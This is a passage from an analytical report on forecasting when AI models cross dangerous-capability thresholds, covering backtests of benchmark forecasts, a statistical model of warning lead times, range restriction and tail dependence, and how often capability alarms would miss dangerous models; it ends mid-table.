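On SWE-bench, both models worked without the elaborate systems behind the best leaderboard results in early 2025, so the comparison with 87% may make the forecast look slightly less accurate than it was. But such systems seem unlikely to have added much. Prompting Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests raised its score only to 81.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%.

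The RE-Bench forecast was 0.73, with no high-elicitation version. It was based on only eight models, which METR had tested without much effort at elicitation. Neither system card reports a directly comparable result, because Anthropic measured research engineering with its own tasks. Opus 4.6 made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's reference solution, but it passed only 66% of the harder tests for a new compiler, against a target of 90%. These mixed results are too loosely comparable to RE-Bench scores to test the forecast.

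### Which step went wrong

Refitting the two steps to Pimpale and colleagues' published scores helps locate the error. In the first step, a straight line through the record-setting LMArena ratings rises about 77 points a year and reaches 1,400 in January 2026. In the second, an S-shaped curve converts that rating to a SWE-bench score of 54%, the same as the published low-elicitation forecast.

But Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, already had a rating of 1,501, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. At 77 points a year, the line wouldn't reach that rating until spring 2027. For a rating of 1,501, the SWE-bench curve predicts a score of about 80%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. The Cybench curve predicts about 88%, which is between the scores of the two Claude models.

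So the forecasters seem to have been roughly right about how strongly general ability ($g$) correlates with each test, for hacking as well as for ordinary coding. But $g$ grew faster than they predicted.

This close match is suggestive rather than firm, and it could be partly luck. Pimpale and colleagues warn that a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changed a good deal during 2025. The later scores also came from better tools than the plain ones used for the low-elicitation curve, which would raise scores at any given rating.

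### Converting a score error into months

Developers need to know how early or late a forecast was, which depends on how steep the curve is. On an S-shaped curve, the log-odds rise by a constant amount each month if general ability grows steadily. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026. In log-odds, that is a rise from 0.66 to 2.20 over 11 months, or about 0.14 a month. (The December date is the median of many resampled fits, so this slope is approximate.)

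Opus 4.5's score of 82% has log-odds of 1.52. The forecast would have reached that level

$$\frac{1.52 - 0.66}{0.14} \approx 6$$

months after January 2026, in July. Anthropic published the score in November 2025, so hacking ability on this test arrived about eight months early. The next model, Opus 4.6, followed less than three months after Opus 4.5. An eight-month error could therefore put a threshold two or three releases away from where a developer expected it.

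The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives a small error in the opposite direction. The high-elicitation forecast would have passed 81% in about October 2025, a month before Opus 4.5 reached that score. Scores then stayed at that level into February 2026, by which time the forecast was about four months too early.

The same error in a predicted score can mean very different errors in timing. On the Cybench curve, going from 50% to 58% takes a little over two months, while going from 90% to 98% takes about a year. A forecast with the backtest error of 0.082 is therefore quite good for timing a threshold near the middle of the curve and nearly useless for one near the top.

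The published date ranges were wide, and one still began too late. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for a score of 90% on Cybench with high elicitation. Opus 4.6 scored 93% in February 2026, although it might have fallen short of 90% on the full set of challenges. The interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan safeguards around.

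### Where the method breaks down

Forecasting needs a few models that have started to succeed. If every model scores zero, any curve that rises later fits the data equally well. When Ruan and colleagues moved to newer benchmarks, they avoided this problem by choosing ones on which some models already beat chance. On the Persian questions, where few models beat chance, the range of plausible forecasts was wide.

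Scores just above zero are only slightly better. On Cybench, a model that solves one challenge scores 2.5%, and a model that solves two scores 5%. That gap is 0.72 in log-odds, or about five months of progress at the forecast rate, and a single lucky attempt could produce it. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, ten of the 16 models with a Cybench score had solved at most two challenges.

Scores on the most dangerous tasks tend to stay near zero the longest. Anthropic's network challenges, which involve attacking several connected machines, are the closest of its tests to a real operation. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one without assistance. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 solved all five it was given, with 30 attempts at each. A forecaster counting only solved challenges would have had almost no data until shortly before models could solve them all. Giving partial credit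 for completed steps would have provided data earlier.

Near the top of the curve, a test stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic considers Cybench saturated because Opus 4.6 solved every challenge it faced at least once in 30 attempts. Most of the company's automated tests of AI research are saturated too. SWE-bench Verified may have stopped distinguishing between models at a score below 100%. Opus 4.6 scored no higher on it than Opus 4.5 did, even though it improved from 59.8% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench and from 37.6% to 68.8% on a test of abstract visual puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve that assumed scores could reach 100%. If the practical ceiling is lower, the forecast will be too high near the top. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one brings back the problem of too few successes.

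New training methods can change the relations these forecasts rely on. Nearly all the models behind the 2025 forecasts had improved mainly through larger and better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced a different approach, training a model to reason at length before it answers. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make their forecasts too conservative. Their measure of compute left out later training stages and the computation a model uses while answering, so it would have missed much of the new progress.

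A change in training data can affect one domain without affecting others. Removing material on cyberattacks, as Moonshot did, lowers a model's hacking score relative to its general scores, and special training on hacking raises it. A curve fitted to earlier models would overestimate the hacking score in the first case and give a falsely reassuring underestimate in the second.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks can also rise without any gain in ability. Anthropic found questions and answers from a mathematics competition in Opus 4.5's training data, even though it had tried to remove them. On one question, the model gave the correct answer although its working led to a different one, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. A forecaster using such scores would overestimate the model's general ability and expect dangerous capabilities too early.

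## When correlated capabilities cross their thresholds

The forecasts for January 2026 went wrong mainly because general ability grew faster than the forecasters expected. A simple growth model can separate the effect of that pace from the effects of correlation and the distance between thresholds. Its numbers are invented, so it can illustrate how these quantities depend on each other but can't predict when a real AI system will become dangerous.

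### From ability to a crossing date

Suppose the shared factor $g$ starts at zero on some agreed date and grows by $v$ points a year. In a domain with a loading of 1, a developer's ability after $t$ years is $vt + s_k$, where $s_k$ is the specific part. Ability reaches the threshold $c_k$ when

$$t_k = \frac{c_k - s_k}{v}$$

If capability rises 15 points a year, a developer whose models are exactly as good in a domain as their general level suggests reaches a threshold of 30 points after two years. A developer whose models are 3 points better in that domain gets there 2.4 months earlier.

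Subtracting one crossing date from another gives the gap between them:

$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{s_2 - s_1}{v}$$

Here $d = c_2 - c_1$ is the distance between the two thresholds in points. The specific parts average zero across developers, so the expected gap is $d/v$. If the thresholds are 10 points apart and growth is 15 points a year, the expected gap is 8 months. It is the same whether the two abilities correlate at 0.9 or at 0.5, because $d/v$ doesn't depend on the correlation.

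### What correlation does to the gap

The same-date correlation, $\rho$, determines how far the actual gap is likely to be from the expected one. Models released at about the same time differ partly because some developers are ahead of the trend in $g$. A developer that is 4 points ahead in everything, and keeps that lead between the two crossings, reaches both thresholds 3.2 months early. Its lead therefore doesn't change the gap, which differs from the expected one only because of the parts specific to each capability.

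Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of ability in each domain among same-date models. The shared part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, which leaves each specific part with a variance of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The difference between two independent specific parts has twice that variance. Taking the square root and dividing by $v$ gives the uncertainty in years:

$$\text{SD of the gap} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{v}$$

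These are the results for $\sigma = 4$ and thresholds 10 points apart:

| Growth in $g$ | Expected gap | Standard deviation at $\rho = 0.9$ | Standard deviation at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 8 months | 1.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 67 points a year | 1.8 months | 0.3 months | 0.7 months |

The slower pace is close to what Epoch AI measured for leading models after April 2024. The faster pace is the steepest slope that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports for Anthropic's models in early 2026, on Anthropic's own version of the index.

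Faster growth leaves much less time to act between the two crossings, but it doesn't make them more likely to happen in the wrong order, because it shortens the gap and its uncertainty in the same proportion. If the specific parts follow a normal distribution, the chance of the wrong order is about 0.6% at $\rho = 0.5$ and practically zero at $\rho = 0.9$.

Real specific parts can be larger than a correlation of 0.9 would suggest. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. At 15 points a year, the 6-point difference between the two fields equals nearly five months of progress. With the invented $\sigma$ of 4, a difference this large would be very unusual at $\rho = 0.9$ but unremarkable at $\rho = 0.5$. This is one noisy case, and Epoch reported it because it stood out.

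Some of this variation is predictable. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), in most generations Claude models have done better in software than their general level suggests. Anthropic could therefore expect its models to reach a coding threshold early and plan for it. Only the part of $s_k$ that changes from model to model remains uncertain.

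The formula describes a single developer, but the first crossing anywhere in the industry may matter more. With five equally advanced developers and $\sigma = 4$, the best one in any given domain will on average be 4.7 points above the typical level, which brings the first crossing forward by nearly four months. The shift is the same in both domains, so the expected gap is still 8 months. But if the correlation is weak, different developers may cross first in the two domains. The warning could then appear at a company that doesn't share it with the company about to build the dangerous model.

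### Unequal loadings

If a domain's loading $\lambda_k$ isn't 1, its crossing date becomes

$$t_k = \frac{c_k - s_k}{\lambda_k v}$$

Suppose the threshold is 18 points for biology and 24 for hacking, and both specific parts are zero. If both loadings are 1 and $g$ grows by 15 points a year, a developer crosses the biology threshold after 14.4 months and the hacking threshold after 19.2. If hacking instead has a loading of 1.5, the developer crosses the hacking threshold first, after 12.8 months.

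An evaluator can't detect this reversal from a correlation coefficient. Correlation doesn't depend on units, so multiplying every model's hacking ability by 1.5 leaves its correlation with biology unchanged. To know the order of the crossings, an evaluator has to measure how fast each ability rises with $g$. Epoch AI's indexes for separate fields don't show this because they are all scaled to the same pace.

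Unequal loadings can also cause a previously reliable warning test to fail. If the dangerous ability has a higher loading than the precursor, it gains on the precursor with every new model. A test that gave early warning in one domain may then give it too late in another where the dangerous ability improves faster, even if the correlations are the same.

### Ability that arrives in jumps

So far $g$ has grown smoothly, but a developer's models come out one at a time. Suppose each new model is $J$ points above the last, and two thresholds are $d$ points apart, with $d$ smaller than $J$. If the thresholds are unrelated to the release schedule, the lower one is equally likely to be anywhere within the jump that first crosses it.

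The release also crosses the upper threshold if the lower one is in the first $J - d$ points of the jump, since that leaves room for $d$ more. Ignoring specific parts, the chance is

$$P(\text{both at once}) = \frac{J-d}{J} = 1 - \frac{d}{J}$$

For thresholds 5 points apart and jumps of 8 points, this is $1 - 5/8$, or 0.375. The same formula works for three or more thresholds if $d$ is the distance from the lowest to the highest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates a jump of about 8 points for Claude Mythos Preview.

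Progress in jumps doesn't change the expected time between crossing the two thresholds. If capability grows 15 points a year in 8-point jumps, a jump comes every 6.4 months. With thresholds 5 points apart, the developer gets no warning 37.5% of the time and 6.4 months of warning 62.5% of the time. The average is 4 months, the same as with smooth growth. But a developer that plans for 4 months will have either more time than it needs or none.

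With thresholds 10 points apart, one 8-point jump can't cross both. In three out of four cases the danger arrives one release after the alarm, and otherwise it arrives two releases after. The average gap is again 8 months.

Competitors' models can fill in some of the gaps between one company's releases. Most record-setting models in Epoch AI's data since late 2024 beat the previous record by less than 3 points, so an observer who tests every company's models sees smaller jumps than one who tests a single company's. This helps only if the companies' models have similar strengths and weaknesses relative to their general ability. A competitor's model that scores between two thresholds in general ability may still be well below both in biology.

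### Lead time against preparation time

If the lower threshold serves as an alarm and the upper one marks the danger, the developer has enough warning when the lead time is longer than it takes to build and test the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take 6 months. With smooth growth and an expected lead of 8 months, the developer has a 92% chance of finishing in time at $\rho = 0.9$ and a 73% chance at $\rho = 0.5$.

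If the safeguards take 10 months, the probability of finishing them in time is 8% with strong correlation and 27% with weak correlation. Weak correlation gives better odds here because the lead time varies more, which leaves some chance that the danger will come unusually late. Strong correlation makes the lead time more predictable, but that helps only if the typical lead time is long enough to finish the safeguards.

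A developer can turn this around and ask how far below the danger to set the alarm. If $P$ is the preparation time in years and $\tau$ is the longest wait until the next test, a developer that wants to be ready 95% of the time needs a distance of

$$d = v(P + \tau) + 1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The first term is how much $g$ grows while the developer waits and prepares. The second is a margin for the specific parts, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of cases on one side.

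With 6 months of preparation, a test every 3 months and growth of 15 points a year, the alarm has to be set 14 points below the danger threshold at $\rho = 0.9$ and 18 points below it at $\rho = 0.5$. If growth is 67 points a year, those distances rise to 53 and 57 points. Both exceed the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's scale, so the alarm would go off for models that nobody considers dangerous. In this example, the pace of growth affects the required distance far more than the correlation does.

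Developers don't know the pace in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than building tests too early. In this model, that means choosing a high value for $v$.

The pace could also change during the lead time. Suppose the threshold for automated research is 4 points above the alarm, and crossing it doubles the rate of progress, as in one of the two cases in Anthropic's policy. The first 4 points take 3.2 months and the remaining 6 take 2.4 months, so the developer has 5.6 months instead of 8.

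#### Several domains at once

If several domains cross their thresholds in one release, the developer needs the same people for several sets of safeguards at once. Some of the work, such as better protection against theft of the weights, covers every domain. Other work has to be done separately for each domain by people who know the field. For its cybersecurity classifiers (programs that flag risky requests), Anthropic had to distinguish computer worms, which have almost no legitimate use, from exploit development, which has some, and from finding vulnerabilities, which defenders do all the time. A classifier for questions about pathogens needs a different set of distinctions.

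Suppose the shared work takes 2 months and each domain then takes the same team another 4. One domain needs 6 months, which fits within an 8-month lead. Three domains need 14 months, so if their deadlines fell together, the team would finish 6 months late. If the deadlines were at least 4 months apart, an 8-month lead on the first would be enough to meet all three. Separate teams could also meet the deadlines, if the company could find enough specialists.

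A developer that runs out of time to finish its safeguards can restrict access while it completes them. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new safeguards. At 67 points a year, $g$ would grow by more than 11 points in nine weeks, enough to cross another threshold 10 points higher.

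### Thresholds without sharp edges

The calculations treat each threshold as an exact number, but developers mostly describe theirs in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy at 25% for defining thresholds in numbers. The policy defined one threshold precisely, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, but didn't explain how the company would measure it.

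A vague threshold is better treated as a band. If two bands are each 6 points wide and their centres are 10 points apart, the true distance between the thresholds could be 4 to 16 points, or 3 to 13 months at 15 points a year. If every position within a band is equally likely, the standard deviation of the gap at $\rho = 0.9$ rises from 1.4 months to 2.4. The wording of the thresholds therefore adds more uncertainty here than the specific parts do.

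Within a band, the crossing date depends on judgement. Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The main evidence was its staff's experience of using the model, which the company admitted is hard for outsiders to check. Two careful evaluators could easily date such a crossing one or two releases apart.

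One remedy is to set the alarm well below the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. For the two bands above, a cautious developer would count on only the 4 points between the top of the alarm's band and the bottom of the danger's.

Thresholds can also move. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that developers will revise theirs as society adapts to more capable AI. If better defences raised every threshold by 3 points a year while $g$ grew by 15, models would gain on the thresholds by only 12 points a year, and the 8-month gap would become 10 months. If attackers learned to use models more effectively, the thresholds would fall and the gap would shrink.

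### Whether distance means anything on a capability scale

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit, so "10 points apart" may not mean anything definite. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues this at length. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Benchmarks can rank models, but they don't show how much the models differ in ability.

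Item response models address this problem by producing a scale with equal units, but the essay points out that the units come from the S-shaped curve the analyst chose. In a comparison by Ho and colleagues, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark scores about as well as the usual curve, with both explaining 86% to 87% of the variance. If analysts let each benchmark have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, so any stretching of the scale that preserves the order is equally valid.

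The same progress can look very different on different scales. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, this gain was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On Epoch AI's index it was 5 points, a quarter of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion.

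Crossing dates don't depend on the scale. Stretching it moves the thresholds along with the models, so the same models cross the same thresholds on the same days. Suppose 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of task length, which was roughly true when Epoch launched it. An alarm at 1 hour and a danger at 4 hours are two doublings apart, and so are an alarm at 12 hours and a danger at 48. The gaps are 3 hours and 36 hours, but each is 10 points on the index, which takes 8 months at 15 points a year. An analyst who used hours would get the same answer if they let the pace in hours increase as models improved.

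This reply works for gaps that have already happened, but less well for forecasts. Predicting a date requires assuming that progress will be steady on a particular scale. Suppose task length rose from 1.5 to 12 hours over the past year. If models keep gaining the same number of points a year, they will reach 48 hours in 8 months. If task length keeps growing by the same number of hours a year, they will take nearly three and a half years. Past data can favour one assumption over the other, but the essay argues that even an apparently steady trend may partly reflect which benchmarks people chose to build. It suggests, without claiming proof, that the apparent acceleration in 2024 came partly from new tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

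The choice of scale also affects the jump formula, because "equally likely to be anywhere within the jump" means different things on different scales. With thresholds 5 points apart and a jump of 8, the chance of crossing both was 37.5%, assuming the lower threshold is equally likely to be at any number of points within the jump. If it is equally likely to be at any number of hours instead, the chance is 25%. Neither figure is more correct, so such probabilities are best treated as rough.

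A developer can avoid some of the problem by identifying which two models each threshold falls between. If one model crosses the warning threshold and the next crosses the dangerous one, the warning came one release ahead, whatever scale is used to measure capability.

### Models that exist before their release

Public release dates can also make the lead time look longer than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. The crossing date in the formula should therefore be the date the developer first has the model.

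If every model stays inside the company for three months before release, outsiders learn of both crossings three months late. The gap between the crossings stays the same, but a regulator that relies on released models loses three months of warning. At 15 points a year, it has 5 months instead of 8. At 67 points a year, the company has built the dangerous model more than a month before the regulator can test the one that sets off the alarm.

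The developer itself can get more warning by testing internal models. If it tests four evenly spaced checkpoints during an 8-point jump, each step is 2 points, and no single step can cross two thresholds that are 5 points apart. But checkpoints may be only days or weeks apart, so an alarm at one of them gives the developer time to prepare only if it is willing to pause training.

### When correlation gives warning and when it brings dangers together

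The jump formula left out specific parts. The table includes them to show when correlation helps. It assumes jumps of 8 points, $\sigma = 4$, and specific parts that are normally distributed and stay the same from one release to the next. Real distributions may have fatter tails among the most capable models.

| Distance from alarm to danger | Correlation | Alarm at least one release earlier | Both in the same release | Danger at least one release earlier |
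|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.9 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 0 points | 0.5 | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 5 points | 0.9 | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 points | 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

When the thresholds are at the same level, strong correlation makes the dangers arrive together. With weaker correlation, they arrive at different times more often, but in half of those cases the danger comes before the warning sign, so the developer gets useful warning only about one time in five.

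When the thresholds are 10 points apart, strong correlation instead makes a warning nearly certain. At 5 points, the strength of the correlation makes almost no difference, because a larger specific part is about as likely to bring the two crossings into the same release as to separate them.

Correlation therefore gives useful warning when the distance between thresholds is greater than both a typical jump and the growth in $g$ during preparation. It makes the thresholds arrive together when they fit within a single jump. The same pair of thresholds can go from one case to the other if progress changes. If two thresholds are 10 points apart, an 8-point jump can't cross both, but a 20-point jump would have an even chance of doing so.

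## Whether the correlation holds among the most capable models

The strongest few models cross each threshold first, so they determine whether a warning comes in time. Published correlations mostly describe weaker models. A benchmark matrix with a hundred rows may include only five leading models, and the correlation could be 0.9 across the whole table but much lower among those five. It can fall simply because the leaders have similar scores, which doesn't make a benign proxy a less accurate guide to danger. The proxy does become less accurate if the correlation falls because the leaders have started to specialise.

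### Less spread, lower correlation

Suppose a proxy and a dangerous ability correlate at 0.9 across all models. The correlation will be lower among the most capable models alone, because their proxy scores are much closer together. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is a familiar problem in university admissions. Austrian medical schools select students by an entrance exam alone, as *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains, so researchers have exam scores for every applicant but later results only for those who got in.

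Let $r$ be the correlation among all models and $u$ the proxy's standard deviation among the leaders, divided by its standard deviation among all models. The correlation among the leaders is then

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the spread shrinks to 30%, a correlation of 0.9 becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.81 + 0.81 \times 0.09}} = \frac{0.27}{0.513} \approx 0.53$$

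The top 1% of a normal distribution has about this much spread, with a standard deviation 31% as large as that of the whole distribution. For the top 10%, the figure is 41%, which would give a correlation of 0.65.

The formula assumes that the same straight line relates the two abilities among the leaders as among the other models, with the same scatter around it. Predictions of the dangerous ability from the proxy therefore have the same typical error in both groups, 0.44 of the ability's overall standard deviation. The correlation falls only because the leaders differ less in what the proxy measures, so it is a mistake to judge a proxy by how well it ranks the top five models. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam in the same way, by how well it ranks the people who passed it, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection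 test*.

The correlation falls further if the evaluator picks the leaders by their average score on both tests, which is roughly equivalent to taking the top models on a general index. If the spread of that average shrinks to 30% of its original size, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.26, and one of 0.8 becomes −0.10. A model that is good at one ability can get into the top group only if it is excellent at the other. Among the selected models, strength in one ability therefore tends to go with relative weakness in the other, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

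The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 across a set of 188 that had more detailed public results. Well-known models were over-represented in that set. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes. But the correlation within the 188 was still about −0.63 after they adjusted for size, so they suspect that selection or differences in training also contributed.

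### Why the best model on a proxy may not be the most dangerous

Even when a proxy score correlates strongly with a dangerous ability, the model with the highest score often isn't the one most capable of it. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) describes the same pattern in sport. Professional basketball players are very tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average player and don't play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best players of their time.

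On a scatter plot, two correlated measures usually form an ellipse. Because the end of the ellipse is rounded, its rightmost point and its highest point are in different places.

Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group. On average the ten are still richer, so intelligence remains a good guide to wealth even though it doesn't identify the richest person.

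In the same way, the best hacking model may rank third or fourth on a general index but be much better at hacking than its general score predicts. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that the model with the best average over six benchmarks ranked 441st in mathematics. An evaluator who can afford only one expensive test should still run it on the model with the highest general score, since that model is the best single guess for the most dangerous one. But a regulator that tests only the top model could easily miss a more dangerous one.

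Comparing two models at a time gives a more precise idea of how well a proxy ranks them. If both measures are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the model with the higher proxy score also has more of the dangerous ability in a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of randomly chosen pairs. That is 86% at a correlation of 0.9 and 68% at 0.53. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

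### Whether extremes come together

A single correlation coefficient also doesn't determine how often two abilities are extreme in the same model. Tail dependence measures this. It is the chance that a model is in the top 1% on one ability given that it is in the top 1% on the other, then the same for the top 0.1%, and so on to the limit. For abilities $X$ and $Y$,

$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 1} P\big(Y > y_q \mid X > x_q\big)$$

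where a fraction $q$ of models score below $x_q$ on the first ability and below $y_q$ on the second. (This $\lambda$ is not a loading.)

AI capability has no natural unit. Tail dependence has the advantage of using only ranks, so stretching either capability scale doesn't change it. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* makes this point about investments, whose owners worry about large losses happening at the same time.

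If two abilities follow a bivariate normal distribution, their tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. The Student t distribution has a similar shape but fatter tails, which means that extreme values are more common. A number called its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, sets how fat they are, with lower values giving fatter tails. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* gives its tail dependence as

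$$\lambda = 2\,P(T > x), \quad \text{with} \quad x^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\,(\nu+1)$$

where $T$ is a Student t variable with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom and $x$ is positive. With a correlation of 0.8 and 4 degrees of freedom, $x$ is 0.745 and $\lambda$ is 0.49.

These are the chances that a model in the top group on one ability is also in the top group on the other, at a correlation of 0.8:

| Top group | Normal | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
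|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 56% | 60% |
| Top 1% | 38% | 52% |
| Top 0.1% | 26% | 50% |
| Top one in a million | 10% | 49% |
| Limit | 0% | 49% |

If scores on two abilities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, a model 2 standard deviations above the mean on one ability is on average 1.6 above the mean on the other, a shortfall of 0.4. A model 5 above the mean on one is on average 4 above on the other, a shortfall of 1. Scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases, so the more extreme a model's score on one ability, the less likely it is to score as high on the other.

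One way to produce a Student t distribution is to draw correlated normal scores for two abilities and multiply both by the same random number, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. Extreme scores then come mostly from large multipliers, which magnify both scores at once. In AI, a training run far larger than any other might act as such a multiplier if it magnified all of the model's strengths. If extreme models instead come from many small advantages that happen to coincide, the normal distribution fits better.

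The choice also affects range restriction. *Some Remarks on T-copulas* (2010) defines a second variable as a weighted sum of a variable $X$ and an independent remainder, then measures their correlation only where $X$ exceeds a cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the correlation tends to 0 if $X$ and the remainder are normal, and to 1 if the tails follow a power law, because scores with such fat tails become more spread out towards the top. The falling correlations in the earlier examples therefore depend on thin tails as well as on the restriction to top scores.

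A few dozen models are too few to show which distribution applies. Among 40 models, four are in the top tenth on the proxy. The normal distribution predicts that 2.2 of them will also be in the top tenth on the dangerous ability, and the Student t predicts 2.4. The distributions differ more in the top 1%, but an analyst would need about 90 models in that group for an 80% chance of distinguishing the two predicted overlaps, 38% and 52%. That means about 9,000 independent models in total, which rules out most variants of the same base model.

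### How often an alarm would miss

Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above average on a dangerous ability, and a developer's alarm goes off when a benign proxy reaches 2 standard deviations above average. Under a bivariate normal distribution, the model's proxy score averages $3\rho$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The alarm misses the model if the score is below 2:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2 - 3\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

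where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Correlation | Average proxy score | Standard deviation | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.31 | 0.3% |

The alarm misses about 80 times as often when the correlation is 0.8 as when it is 0.95, although both sound strong. Many measured correlations between benchmarks are between 0.7 and 0.9, and sampling error alone can easily move an estimate by 0.1.

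The developer could set the alarm lower. At a correlation of 0.8, it would have to go off at 1.4 standard deviations to miss only 5% of such models. About 8% of all models would then set it off, up from 2%, and each alarm would require an expensive investigation.

Range restriction can cause a serious error in this calculation. An evaluator might measure a correlation of 0.53 among leading models and combine it with standard deviations from the whole population. The formula would then give a miss rate of 69%, but the true rate is 5% if the whole population's correlation is 0.9 and the leaders' is lower only because they vary less. The correlation and the standard deviations have to come from the same group of models.

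Fat tails can make this alarm better or worse, depending on how the developer sets the levels. Under the Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.8, it would miss 34% of models at exactly 3 standard deviations, because the proxy scatters more widely around an extreme score. Models that far up are also about five times as common as under the normal distribution. If the developer instead made both levels as rare as 2 and 3 standard deviations are under a normal distribution, the miss rate would fall to 12%. Developers define thresholds by what a model can do, not by how rare it is, so the 34% figure is probably more relevant.

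### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

So far, abilities have been related in the same way in weak and strong models. Psychologists have long debated whether the shared factor matters less among people of high ability. In 1927 Charles Spearman proposed that test scores correlate less among people with high *g* than among people with low *g*, a pattern now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One interpretation is that able people are more specialised.

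*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. When researchers split the children by their scores on a verbal test, the first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. The first component also accounted for more of the variance among low scorers when the researchers split the children by spatial or numerical scores.

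Other results are less clear. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that a meta-analysis supported Spearman's law of diminishing returns, but that only a little more than half of the studies in it did so directly. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

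The pattern can also appear for reasons unrelated to ability. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered to different degrees from something like illness or low motivation. A badly affected person does poorly on every test, which puts them among the low scorers and strengthens the correlations there. Poor elicitation could have the same effect if an evaluator's software works badly with some AI models. Those models would score low on everything, making the correlations among weak models look stronger than they should.

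Newer studies avoid splitting people into groups. They add a squared term to the factor equation, as *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* explains. In this report's notation,

$$a_k = \lambda_k\,g + \kappa_k\,g^2 + s_k$$

and a negative $\kappa_k$ means that the ability rises more slowly as $g$ increases. For a dangerous ability, that would delay the crossing as well as weaken the correlation. Correlations could also weaken because the specific parts grow, in which case some models would cross earlier than expected and others later.

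### The general factor in AI, period by period

Krakauer argues that AI's general factor has risen and then fallen. The evidence is a separate component analysis for each period, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
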